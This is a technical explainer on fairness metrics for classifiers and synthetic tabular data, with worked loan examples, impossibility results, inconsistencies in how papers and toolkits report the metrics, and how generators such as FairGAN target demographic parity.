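# Fairness metrics for generated data: demographic parity, equalised odds and equality of opportunity

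## What do the three metrics measure?

Fairness metrics are numerical tests of whether a decision procedure treats groups of people alike. Researchers devised the common ones for classifiers, the models that sort applicants into categories such as "lend" and "refuse", and later applied them to generated data, such as artificial loan files, census rows or hiring records that a model produces in place of real ones. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. Equalised odds makes that comparison twice, once among the people who would repay the loan (or do the job well) and once among those who would not. Equality of opportunity makes it only among those who would. A classifier can score perfectly on one of these metrics and badly on another.

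A generator is a model that learns the distribution of a real dataset, meaning which values occur, how often and in what combinations, and then draws new records, called synthetic data, from what it has learned. In one widely used design, the generative adversarial network, two neural networks train against each other. *FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) describes how the generator turns random noise into fake records while a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the discriminator can no longer do so. Other generators count how often pairs of values occur together in the real table, then sample records that reproduce those counts.

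Hospitals, lending regulators and statistical agencies publish synthetic data mainly to protect privacy, as Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) note in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*. Many of their generators come with a guarantee of differential privacy, a mathematical cap on how much any one person's record can influence the output. (The literature shortens both differential privacy and demographic parity to DP, so a "DP generator" may be private, fair or both.)

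Fairness matters for generated data because an accurate copy of unfair records is also unfair. If a bank's past decisions favoured one ethnic group, a generator that learns them well will reproduce the pattern. Deleting the ethnicity column does not fix this, because postcode can serve as a proxy, a feature that carries information about ethnicity, and a model can still refuse people based on postcode.

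In *DECAF*, Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) argue for removing bias from data before publishing it. People who download a public dataset may not know that it is biased or how to correct it, and some will consider only accuracy. If the publisher corrects the data once, every later user benefits without doing anything. However, their formal guarantee covers only the best possible predictor of the synthetic label, which assumes a flexible model and plenty of synthetic records.

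Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* that a debiasing generator is designed to learn a distribution that differs from the real one. They prefer to call synthetic data fair when it is equally useful for every group. A perfect copy of biased records meets that definition but may fail all three metrics described here.

### The rates and the metrics

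Each record holds a protected attribute, A, which is the group membership across which one judges fairness, such as sex or race. It also holds a label, Y, the recorded outcome to be predicted, such as "repaid the loan", and some other features. A downstream classifier is a model trained on synthetic data to predict the label and then used for decisions. Ŷ stands for its prediction, with 1 for the favourable outcome. Four rates do all the work, each worked out separately for every group a:

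- **Base rate**, P(Y = 1 | A = a): the share of the group whose real label is positive.
- **Selection rate**, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a): the share for whom the classifier predicts the positive outcome.
- **True positive rate**, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a): the share of truly positive people whom the classifier selects.
- **False positive rate**, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a): the share of truly negative people whom the classifier selects.

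In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In Group 1, 60 would repay, and in Group 0, 30 would, so the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. Real lenders never have figures this clean. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and that repayment histories can miss loans that immigrant communities repaid outside formal banks.

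Suppose a classifier approves, in every group, 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| Group 1 | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Refused | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

| Group 0 | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Refused | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

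**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The loan classifier selects 38% of Group 0 and 56% of Group 1, so its demographic parity gap is 0.18. A gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates, and the metric holds when the gap is zero.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) is the usual reference for the formal definition of demographic parity, which it calls "statistical parity". The definition allows a tolerance, so a classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the total variation distance between the two groups' outcome distributions is at most ε. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. With only two outcomes, it equals the difference in selection rates, so the loan classifier satisfies parity up to bias 0.18. Dwork and colleagues thought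 the definition inadequate. In one of their examples, a firm fills its quota from a disliked group with unqualified people to build a case against hiring from that group later.

Demographic parity does not use the label, which here is whether an applicant would repay. With 100 applicants in each group, a lender could approve 40 people from Group 1 who would all repay and 40 people chosen at random from Group 0, of whom on average only 12 would repay. Both selection rates would be 0.4, so demographic parity would hold exactly.

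**Equalised odds** brings the label in. It comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who define it as independence of the prediction and the protected attribute once one knows the label. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, that means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The formula requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. The loan classifier meets both conditions, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in each group, although it selects 56 people from one group and 38 from the other. The lender who drew at random from Group 0 meets neither condition. That lender approves 40 of the 60 repayers in Group 1 but only 12 of the 30 in Group 0, a gap of 0.27 in true positive rates. The same lender approves no defaulters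 in Group 1 but 28 of the 70 in Group 0, a gap of 0.40 in false positive rates.

Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfectly accurate classifier would always meet, and equalised odds is one. Such a classifier can still violate demographic parity. In this example, it would approve 60 applicants from one group and 30 from the other, a gap of 0.30 that reflects a general conflict between the metrics.

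**Equality of opportunity**, from the same paper, keeps only the y = 1 part:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equality of opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, but it allows false positive rates to differ. Suppose the lender relaxes its standards in Group 0 and approves 21 of the 70 future defaulters instead of 14, while still approving 24 repayers. The group's false positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Equality of opportunity still holds, but equalised odds now has a gap of 0.1.

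Hardt and colleagues also use a graph to show how their two metrics are related. Each group is a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. Equalised odds holds when the two groups' points coincide, while equality of opportunity requires only that they be at the same height. In the original loan example, both groups are at (0.2, 0.8).

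The same plot shows how well a classifier separates repayers from defaulters. A classifier on the diagonal approves both at the same rate, so it does no better than chance. A point's height above the diagonal is the classifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. This difference is its predictive signal, which is 0.6 for both groups in the loan example.

When a gap is very small, it is worth checking the predictive signal too, because a lender who refuses everyone meets all three metrics. *FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a small neural network trained on data from TabFairGAN, an earlier fair generator. TabFairGAN had learned from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The network had a gap of 0.0 between men and women on all three metrics. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its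 success rates on truly positive and truly negative people, was 0.5, which corresponds to zero predictive signal.

### Where the reading is taken

The formulas above assume a classifier and some people to test it on. With synthetic data, it matters whether there is a classifier and which people it is tested on.

The quickest check uses only the labels in the synthetic data, and is the only one that needs no classifier. Xu and colleagues define a labelled dataset as fair if each group has the same share of positive labels, and call the difference in shares the dataset's discrimination. This check can measure only demographic parity, because true and false positive rates compare predictions with labels, and here there are no predictions. A generator that copied the loan applicants faithfully would produce labels with a gap of 0.30, whereas the classifier described above has a gap of 0.18. Software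 can obscure the difference between these two measurements. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a widely used toolkit, uses the name "statistical parity difference" both for the gap in a dataset's labels and for the gap in a model's predictions.

Alternatively, one can train a classifier on part of the synthetic data and test it on the rest. All three metrics can then be computed, with the synthetic labels treated as the true labels. Sometimes this is the best available option. *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) mentions data on human trafficking, which is so sensitive that an analyst may have only synthetic records for both training and testing, even though the finished model will make decisions about real people.

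Classifiers trained on synthetic records are tested on real ones so that a generator cannot do well by producing data for a fairer population than the one it learned from. Golob and colleagues measure every gap this way. In their illustration, a classifier trained on a synthetic version of Adult predicts a high income for 50% of the real men and 17% of the real women in the test sample, a demographic parity gap of 0.33. Van Breugel and colleagues similarly define synthetic data as fair with respect to a particular population if the best predictor trained on them satisfies the chosen metric in that population.

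Shuffling the group-membership column in the 200 loan records is a crude trick that shows how much the readings can differ. Of the 200 people, 90 would repay, so after the shuffle each "group" has about 45 repayers and the gap in the labels is close to zero. A classifier tested on the shuffled records will also look fair, because the recorded group is now unrelated to anything else in the record. But the shuffle leaves the link between postcode and repayment intact, and the classifier learns it. Real applicants' postcodes do differ by group, so the difference in selection rates returns when the classifier is used on them. Xu and colleagues describe a version of this trick as a warning, and so do van Breugel and colleagues.

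The choice of classifier also affects the figures. One version of FairFinGAN trains its generator towards demographic parity. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, Le Quy and colleagues found a gap of 0.199 in the real labels and 0.137 in the labels generated by this version. They then trained four ordinary classifiers using five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of a dataset and tests on the remainder. The gap was 0.132 for a decision tree, 0.001 for logistic regression, 0.004 for a neural network and 0.009 for a nearest-neighbour method. The data would therefore seem almost perfectly fair if judged by logistic regression alone, even though most of the bias remained with the decision tree. The decision tree was also by far the best predictor, with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 against 0.51 to 0.57 for the others, so part of the apparent fairness is probably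 due to weak prediction.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Research on fairness still uses what Mitchell and colleagues call "wildly inconsistent terminology". Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source library, lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact as other names for demographic parity. Andrey and colleagues use "disparate impact" for a quite different criterion, equal usefulness. Some authors also use a metric's name for the gap between groups. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), on a generator built from decision trees, reports success in "reducing statistical parity", meaning that the gap shrank and parity improved.

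Papers may use the same name for a metric but calculate it differently. Many report the difference between two rates, for which the ideal is 0, and others divide the smaller rate by the larger, for which the ideal is 1. The loan classifier's selection rates of 0.38 and 0.56 give a difference of 0.18 and a ratio of 0.68. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), on a recent generator for tables, reports average ratios of 0.702 for demographic parity and 0.686 for equalised odds. These cannot be compared with the gaps that Golob and colleagues report, because a ratio does not determine the difference. Selection rates of 70.2% and 100% give a ratio of 0.702 and a difference of almost 0.30, while rates of 7.02% and 10% give the same ratio and a difference of 0.03.

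Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, show that one minus the ratio equals the difference divided by the larger rate. When rates are low, a small difference can therefore correspond to a large disproportion. If a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend, the difference is 0.01, but Black defendants are wrongly labelled at twice the rate. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five teams that had used one of the two measures in training why they had chosen it, and all five had used the difference because earlier papers did.

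A ratio above 0.8 does not necessarily indicate fairness. The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal employment law, where it helps to establish a preliminary case of discrimination, and Fairlearn's guide argues that it has no validity outside that setting.

Equalised odds involves two gaps, but most authors want to report one number. Fairlearn returns the larger gap by default and the average as an option. Le Quy and colleagues add the gaps, so their scores can exceed 1, and one reaches 1.33. The AI Fairness 360 toolkit offers two averages. Its "average odds error" uses absolute values, while its "average odds difference" keeps the signs and so can be zero when a group does worse on one rate and better on the other. The *EqualizedOddsImprovement* score in SDV, a software package for synthetic data, takes one minus the larger gap for a classifier trained on synthetic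 data, compares it with the same quantity for a classifier trained on real data, and rescales the result so that 0.5 means no change. A classifier trained on synthetic data can therefore score 0.5 however unfair it is, as long as the one trained on real data is equally unfair.

Finally, some papers use the term "equalised odds" but compute equality of opportunity. Pereira and colleagues use the heading "Equal Opportunity/ Equality of Odds" for a formula that contains only true positive rates. *Generating Synthetic Fair Syntax-agnostic Data by Learning and Distilling Fair Representation* (Sikder, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues, 2024) defines "equalized odds" using only true positive rates. Its ratio version also leaves out false positive rates, although the paper introduces it as requiring them to be equal too. Results computed this way don't show how the groups compare on false positives.

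Suppose the classifier in the loan example treats Group 1 as before but does worse on Group 0, with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.4. It now approves 21 of the 30 repayers and 28 of the 70 defaulters in Group 0. The gap between the groups is 0.1 in true positive rate and 0.2 in false positive rate.

| Published as a measure of equalised odds | Used by | Score here | Score if met |
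|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two gaps | Le Quy and colleagues | 0.30 | 0 |
| Larger gap | Fairlearn, by default | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average of the absolute gaps | AIF360; Fairlearn, as an option | 0.15 | 0 |
| True positive gap only | Pereira and colleagues | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average of the signed gaps | AIF360 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two ratios | Fairlearn, by default | 0.50 | 1 |
| True positive ratio only | Sikder and colleagues | 0.88 | 1 |

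Readers can calculate every line of this table from each group's true and false positive rates, but they can seldom recover those rates from one of the scores. In the discussion of a Fairlearn code change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one contributor similarly advised computing the two kinds of error separately so that any trade-off between them stays visible.

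## Why can one classifier not satisfy all three?

A group's selection rate is determined by its base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. So when base rates differ between groups, a classifier can meet both demographic parity and equalised odds only if it predicts no better than chance. Equality of opportunity is easier to combine with demographic parity, but the groups' false positive rates then have to differ.

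### The identity

Write p for a group's base rate, T for its true positive rate and F for its false positive rate. Truly positive people make up a share p of the group, and the classifier selects a share T of them. Truly negative people make up the remaining 1 − p, and it selects a share F of them. The selection rate s is therefore

s = pT + (1 − p)F

In the loan example, this gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for Group 1 and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for Group 0, as before.

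For two groups, a and b, the difference in selection rates is

s_a − s_b = p_aT_a + (1 − p_a)F_a − p_bT_b − (1 − p_b)F_b

To see where the difference comes from, suppose group a kept its own base rate but had group b's true and false positive rates. Its selection rate would then be p_aT_b + (1 − p_a)F_b. Subtracting this quantity from the right-hand side, adding it back and collecting terms gives

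s_a − s_b = p_a(T_a − T_b) + (1 − p_a)(F_a − F_b) + (p_a − p_b)(T_b − F_b)

Under equalised odds, T_a − T_b and F_a − F_b are both zero, so the products containing them are zero too. The demographic parity gap then equals the base-rate gap multiplied by T_b − F_b. The loan classifier has the same T and F in both groups, so its demographic parity gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The identity also holds for classifiers that violate equalised odds. In the earlier variation on the loan example, the classifier does worse on Group 0, with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.4. The demographic parity gap falls from 0.18 to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.07. Judged by selection rates alone, this is an improvement, even though the classifier refuses more of Group 0's repayers and approves twice as many of its defaulters.

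The identity is exact, but it doesn't give a unique way to split the gap, so the last product can't be read as the part that base rates explain. If the groups swap roles in the formula, the size of the total is still 0.07, but the base-rate product doubles from 0.09 to 0.18.

### What unequal base rates rule out

Suppose a classifier meets both demographic parity and equalised odds. The selection rates are equal, and so are T and F, which leaves

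0 = (p_a − p_b)(T − F)

A classifier can satisfy all three metrics only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions carry no signal. The neural network that Le Quy and colleagues trained on TabFairGAN's data is an example of the second case, since it has no gaps between groups and no predictive signal.

This result is not new. Mitchell and colleagues listed it in their catalogue and credited it to Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, add a geometric version, using Hardt and colleagues' graph of T against F. If a group's selection rate is fixed at s, its possible points lie on a straight line:

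T = s/p − F(1 − p)/p

The slope is −0.67 for Group 1 and −2.33 for Group 0. Both lines pass through the point (s, s), since a lottery that selects people with probability s has T = F = s. Lines with different slopes cross only once, so the two groups can share only this point. It lies on the diagonal, where the predictive signal is zero.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the options with 8,000 hypothetical mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. Each cell below gives the rate for experienced workers first, then for young workers.

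| Classifier | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Metrics met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | All three |
| B | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | Equalised odds, equality of opportunity |
| C | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 | Demographic parity, equality of opportunity |

Classifier A meets everything because it is no better than a lottery.

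As long as equalised odds holds, better prediction widens the demographic parity gap, which reaches the full difference in base rates between the groups when prediction is perfect.

Demographic parity limits accuracy when the groups' base rates differ, even without equalised odds. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap. Suppose the lender approves 45 people in each group of 100. In Group 1, 60 people would repay, so the lender must refuse at least 15 of them. In Group 0, only 30 would repay, so at least 15 of the loans go to people who will default. Each group's error rate is at least 0.15, so the two add up to at least 0.30, which is the base-rate gap. Approving any other number between 30 and 60 moves mistakes from one group to the other without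 reducing the total. Zhao and Gordon also note that the bound weights both groups equally regardless of their size. If one group is a small minority, overall accuracy can be high while that group has a high error rate.

A better-known impossibility result concerns calibration, which requires scores to match observed rates in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be positive. The result became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants labelled higher risk, about the same share of each race was rearrested. In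 *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibration and equal average scores across groups within each outcome class can both hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction removes this conflict but maximises the one between demographic parity and equalised odds.

### Demographic parity with equality of opportunity

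Equality of opportunity does not require equal false positive rates, so a difference in these rates between groups can cancel the effect of unequal base rates. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes more generally that relaxing equalised odds in this way removes some of its incompatibilities.

Suppose the lender approves 50 people in each group, with a true positive rate of 0.8 in both. In Group 1, it approves 48 of the 60 repayers and 2 of the 40 defaulters, a false positive rate of 0.05. In Group 0, it approves 24 of the 30 repayers and 26 of the 70 defaulters, a false positive rate of 0.37. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity both hold, but equalised odds does not, because the false positive rates differ by 0.32.

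This version needs a classifier that screens Group 1 better than the original, which approved 8 defaulters there. A lender without one can keep Group 1's 56 approvals and raise Group 0's to 56. It would split Group 0's applicants at random, following the classifier's decision for 57%, approving 34% regardless of it and refusing the other 9%. On average, this approves 24 repayers and 32 defaulters in Group 0, so the group's true positive rate stays at 0.8 but its false positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.46.

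With equal selection rates and equal true positive rates, the identity reduces to

F_b − F_a = (T − F_b)(p_a − p_b)/(1 − p_a)

For the loan applicants, the gap in false positive rates is therefore 0.75 times the predictive signal in Group 0. The group with the lower base rate has the higher false positive rate for any classifier that does better than chance. Whether this favours the group depends on the consequences of a false positive. A job offer to someone less suited to the work may still benefit that person, but Mitchell and colleagues note that a loan to someone who can't repay it can damage the borrower's credit score.

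The two metrics also limit how selective the lender can be. To approve every repayer in both groups, it must approve at least 60 people in each, and at least 30 of those in Group 0 will default.

### How much signal do small gaps allow?

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and few people who use these metrics insist on it. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, worked out how much predictive signal a classifier can have if it is allowed small gaps. Their bound follows from the identity. Move the base-rate product to one side and take absolute values. Because the weights p_a and 1 − p_a add up to 1, the two products containing error-rate differences cannot together exceed the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. So, for either group,

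|T − F| ≤ (selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

The original loan classifier meets this bound exactly, since 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. If a regulator required every gap to be at most 0.05, the predictive signal could not exceed 0.10/0.3, or 0.33. With a base-rate gap of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the limit would be 0.17.

Smola and Smola also show that the bound is attainable up to a point. The method takes a decision rule that meets equalised odds and replaces its output with a fixed decision for a random share of people. Suppose the lender automatically refuses a random half of all applicants and uses the classifier for the rest. The true positive rate falls to 0.4 and the false positive rate to 0.1 in both groups. Selection rates fall to 0.28 and 0.19, which halves the demographic parity gap to 0.09 and the predictive signal to 0.3. This is the best possible trade-off between the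 two, but it is hard to see how it helps Group 0, where approvals have fallen from 38 to 19. Automatically approving that half instead would give 78 and 69 approvals, with the same gap and the same signal.

A related result puts the cost in terms of mistakes. For a rule that meets equalised odds, the overall error rate is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection-rate gap / base-rate gap)

where p is now the base rate of the whole population, which is 0.45 for the loan applicants. With a selection-rate gap of 0.18 the error rate must be at least 0.18, and the loan classifier's is 0.20. If the lender removes the gap altogether while keeping equalised odds, the minimum is 0.45, which it could achieve by refusing everyone.

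### From one classifier to every classifier

Someone who publishes a dataset doesn't know which classifiers other people will train on it, so an appealing goal is to produce features that make every classifier fair. Researchers who study fair representations try to do this with encoders, which are models that turn each record into new features. The encoder is meant to remove information about the protected attribute and keep whatever helps predict the label.

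Smola and Smola prove that this goal is out of reach when base rates differ. For every classifier to meet both demographic parity and equalised odds, the features must have the same distribution in the two groups, both overall and among people with the same label. To compare whole distributions instead of single rates, the proof uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. A suitable kernel turns each distribution into a vector, and two distributions have the same vector only if they are identical. The earlier identity then holds for vectors:

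δ = p_aδ_1 + (1 − p_a)δ_0 + (p_a − p_b)ω

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' feature distributions, δ_1 is that difference among truly positive people, and δ_0 is that difference among truly negative people. The vector ω is the difference between the feature distributions of truly positive and truly negative people in group b, which is the predictive signal of the features. If δ, δ_1 and δ_0 are all zero and the base rates differ, ω must also be zero, so the features contain no information about the label. The bound for small gaps also holds, with the lengths of these vectors in place of the gaps.

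Smola and Smola write about encoders, but their proof uses only the joint distribution of features, label and protected attribute, so it applies equally to the records a generator produces. If the synthetic labels have unequal base rates, no generator can make the synthetic features both useful and safe for every classifier. A particular classifier may still meet one of the metrics on informative features.

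The paper's title refers to a broader claim that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. But Smola and Smola acknowledge that the remaining difference may not matter for a given decision, and that a finite list can certify a limited class of comparisons, such as those based on the averages of the input features.

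### The trade-off in real data

Smola and Smola computed the best available trade-off on three datasets. Their method first estimates each person's probability of a positive label, using a model not trained on that person's record. The decision rule then picks a cut-off at random from a list, with probabilities that may differ between groups, and selects people whose scores exceed it. A group's true positive, false positive and selection rates are averages over the possible cut-offs, so they are linear in these probabilities. Standard linear programming software can therefore find the probabilities that give the most signal for a fixed total of gaps. Hardt and colleagues had used the same kind of rule to minimise error under equalised odds.

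The resulting curve, or frontier, follows the straight line of the bound up to the highest signal possible with exact equalised odds. Any further signal requires unequal error rates, and the frontier bends below the line.

The Adult dataset had income as its label and men and women as its groups. COMPAS covered 5,278 Black and white defendants, and its label was reoffending within two years. The third dataset contained 195,665 California census responses from 2018, with income as the label and white and non-white respondents as the groups. Smola and Smola report the base-rate gaps and the signal under equalised odds, and the other two columns can be calculated from these.

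| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Most signal under exact equalised odds | Resulting demographic parity gap | Most signal if the gaps total 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.126 | 0.10 |
| COMPAS | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.040 | 0.15 |
| California census | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.055 | 0.23 |

The conflict is sharpest on Adult, where a classifier that satisfies equalised odds can be fairly good but has a demographic parity gap of almost 13 percentage points. Reducing the sum of the gaps to 0.02 would remove most of its predictive signal. The demographic parity gap is smaller on COMPAS, partly because the scores predict reoffending poorly.

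Equalised odds also reduced the signal in the group that was easier to predict, without improving it in the other. On Adult, the best signal that any rule based on the scores achieved was 0.633 in one group and 0.730 in the other, but equalised odds limited both to 0.633. In all 30 runs, ten random splits of each dataset, the common signal equalled the best achieved in the group that was harder to predict.

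These figures describe the data to which Smola and Smola fitted the rules. On new records the rules no longer satisfied equalised odds exactly, and the sum of the gaps was 1.09 times the theoretical minimum for their signal on Adult, 1.87 times on COMPAS and 1.005 times on the census data. The Adult and census results are close to the minimum. The COMPAS result is inconclusive, because the test had so little statistical power that a rule with 2.4 times the minimum would also have passed. Smola and Smola report that they chose this way of averaging the runs after seeing the figures. The alternative gave ratios of 1.17, 2.60 and 1.10, and the differences from the minimum on Adult and COMPAS were barely statistically significant at the 5% level.

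They also tested three kinds of fair encoder, one of them trained against an adversary that predicts the protected attribute. Every classifier trained on the encoders' features was under the bound. The algebra guarantees this for any set of records, so, as Smola and Smola point out, it is not evidence for the theorem. But most of the classifiers were far under the bound, so they lost much more signal than their fairness required. On Adult, the encoders were probably not the main cause of this loss. When Smola and Smola applied their own decision rules to the encoders' features, the rules kept between 93% and 98% of the signal available from the original features, at each encoder's best setting.

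Existing methods for training a fair classifier directly did better. Exponentiated gradient, which repeatedly retrains a classifier with changing penalties for unfairness, came close to the frontier on Adult when it had the same objective and a tight tolerance. On the census data it sometimes beat the computed frontier on new records, so the frontier is only an estimate of the best trade-off and not a true limit like the straight line.

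### Where the conflict disappears

If base rates are equal, the base-rate product in the identity is zero however good the classifier is. In that case, any classifier that meets equalised odds also meets demographic parity, and any classifier that meets both demographic parity and equality of opportunity also meets equalised odds. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity.

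If base rates differ only moderately, approximate fairness may be enough. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners are often comfortable with differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They studied false negative rates, false positive rates and precision (the share of selected people who are truly positive), which also cannot all be equal when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Both in theory and on five real datasets, they found many possible models that came close to equality on all three. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate versions of their own conditions still require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but they did not explore how much base rates can differ, or how imperfect prediction can be, in practice.

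Bell and colleagues did not include demographic parity in this analysis, but the bound from Smola and Smola gives a rough idea of what is possible. In the United States, the high-school graduation rate is about 10 percentage points lower for Black and Brown students than for white students. With this base-rate difference of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.05 for every gap, the bound on predictive signal is 1, which is no restriction. For the loan applicants, whose base rates are three times as far apart, the same tolerances give the limit of 0.33 calculated above.

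The proof also depends on the label having only two values. Suppose a lender sorts people into those who repay on time, repay late or default. The shares are 50%, 20% and 30% in one group, and 30%, 60% and 10% in the other. A classifier that approves 90% of those who repay on time, 50% of those who repay late and 10% of those who default will approve 58% of each group. It treats people with the same outcome alike, selects both groups at the same rate and still predicts well. However, the selection rates match only because these particular shares happen to balance, and most work on fair generators uses labels with two values.

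A generator can also remove the conflict from its own data by changing the labels. Suppose it produces synthetic loan records in which 45% of each group have the label "repaid". The base rates are now equal, so a classifier that predicts these labels perfectly would meet all three metrics on the synthetic records. Real applicants would still have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3. If the classifier selected the same share of each group of real applicants and predicted better than chance, its error rates on them would have to differ between the groups.

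## How is a generator made to meet demographic parity?

Most fair generators for tables aim at demographic parity, mainly because it is the only one of the three metrics that a publisher can check from the labels alone. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023) chose it in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* because a publisher can control it without feedback from any later use of the data. Van Breugel and colleagues consider equality of opportunity incompatible with their method because that metric depends on the predictions of a later classifier.

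Equal shares of positive labels are easy to produce. In the loan data, a publisher could copy the records of Group 0's 30 repayers until there were 105. With the 70 defaulters unchanged, repayers would make up 60% of the group, as in Group 1. Krchova and colleagues call such data "naively fair", because classifiers trained on them can still select real people at unequal rates. Researchers have therefore looked for other things to constrain, including the features, the way labels depend on features, and the predictions of a classifier.

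### Making the groups' records alike

Xu and colleagues presented FairGAN in 2018 as the first generative adversarial network for fair data. It constrains both features and labels. The generator, G, receives random noise and a group, a, and produces features x and a label y. One discriminator, D₁, receives complete records, including the group, and estimates the probability that each is real. A second discriminator, D₂, is an adversary that receives only the generated features and label and estimates the probability that they belong to Group 1. The discriminators train to maximise the following quantity, and the generator trains to minimise it:

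V₁ + λV₂

V₁ = E_real[log D₁(x, y, a)] + E_generated[log(1 − D₁(x, y, a))]

V₂ = E_generated, a = 1[log D₂(x, y)] + E_generated, a = 0[log(1 − D₂(x, y))]

E means the average over the records named after it, and λ is a weight that the user chooses. If both discriminators are as good as possible, the generator is minimising, apart from a constant,

2 × JSD(real records, generated records) + 2λ × JSD(generated Group 1, generated Group 0)

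JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they are identical. The first term is smaller when the generated data are closer to the real data. The second is zero when features and label have the same joint distribution in both groups, which is a much stricter condition than demographic parity. In the loan example, the two groups would need the same mix of postcodes, savings and jobs as well as the same share of repayers. If the real groups differ, the two terms can't both be zero, so λ sets the trade-off between them.

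Giving the group to the first discriminator is important. Xu and colleagues also built two simpler versions. One assigned sex at random after generating everything else, and the other kept the adversary but withheld sex from the first discriminator. On Adult, the gap in the labels was 0.003 for the first version and 0.006 for the second, compared with 0.041 for FairGAN and 0.199 in the real data. The simpler versions had smaller gaps only because they amount to the shuffling trick described earlier.

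A toy dataset with a single feature, centred on 1 in one group and on 3 in the other, shows the difference. Both simpler versions gave each group the same two-peaked mixture of values around 1 and 3. FairGAN moved both groups towards a single peak with similar averages, so the feature was no longer a good predictor of the group. The loss does not guarantee this outcome, because the two-peaked mixture also makes its second term zero.

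On the Adult dataset, FairGAN removed only part of the information about sex. Xu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict sex from the other features and averaged its error rates for men and women. The average was 15% on the real data and 39% on FairGAN's data, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) have a similar aim in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, but they do not single out a label. They argue that publishers often don't know what people will use the data for. If a bank makes its data fair for predicting loan decisions, someone may still use them to predict income, and the bank's work doesn't guarantee that those predictions will be fair. They therefore define fair data as data in which all the other columns, taken together, are independent of the protected attribute. Demographic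 parity would then hold in the synthetic data whichever column was used as the label.

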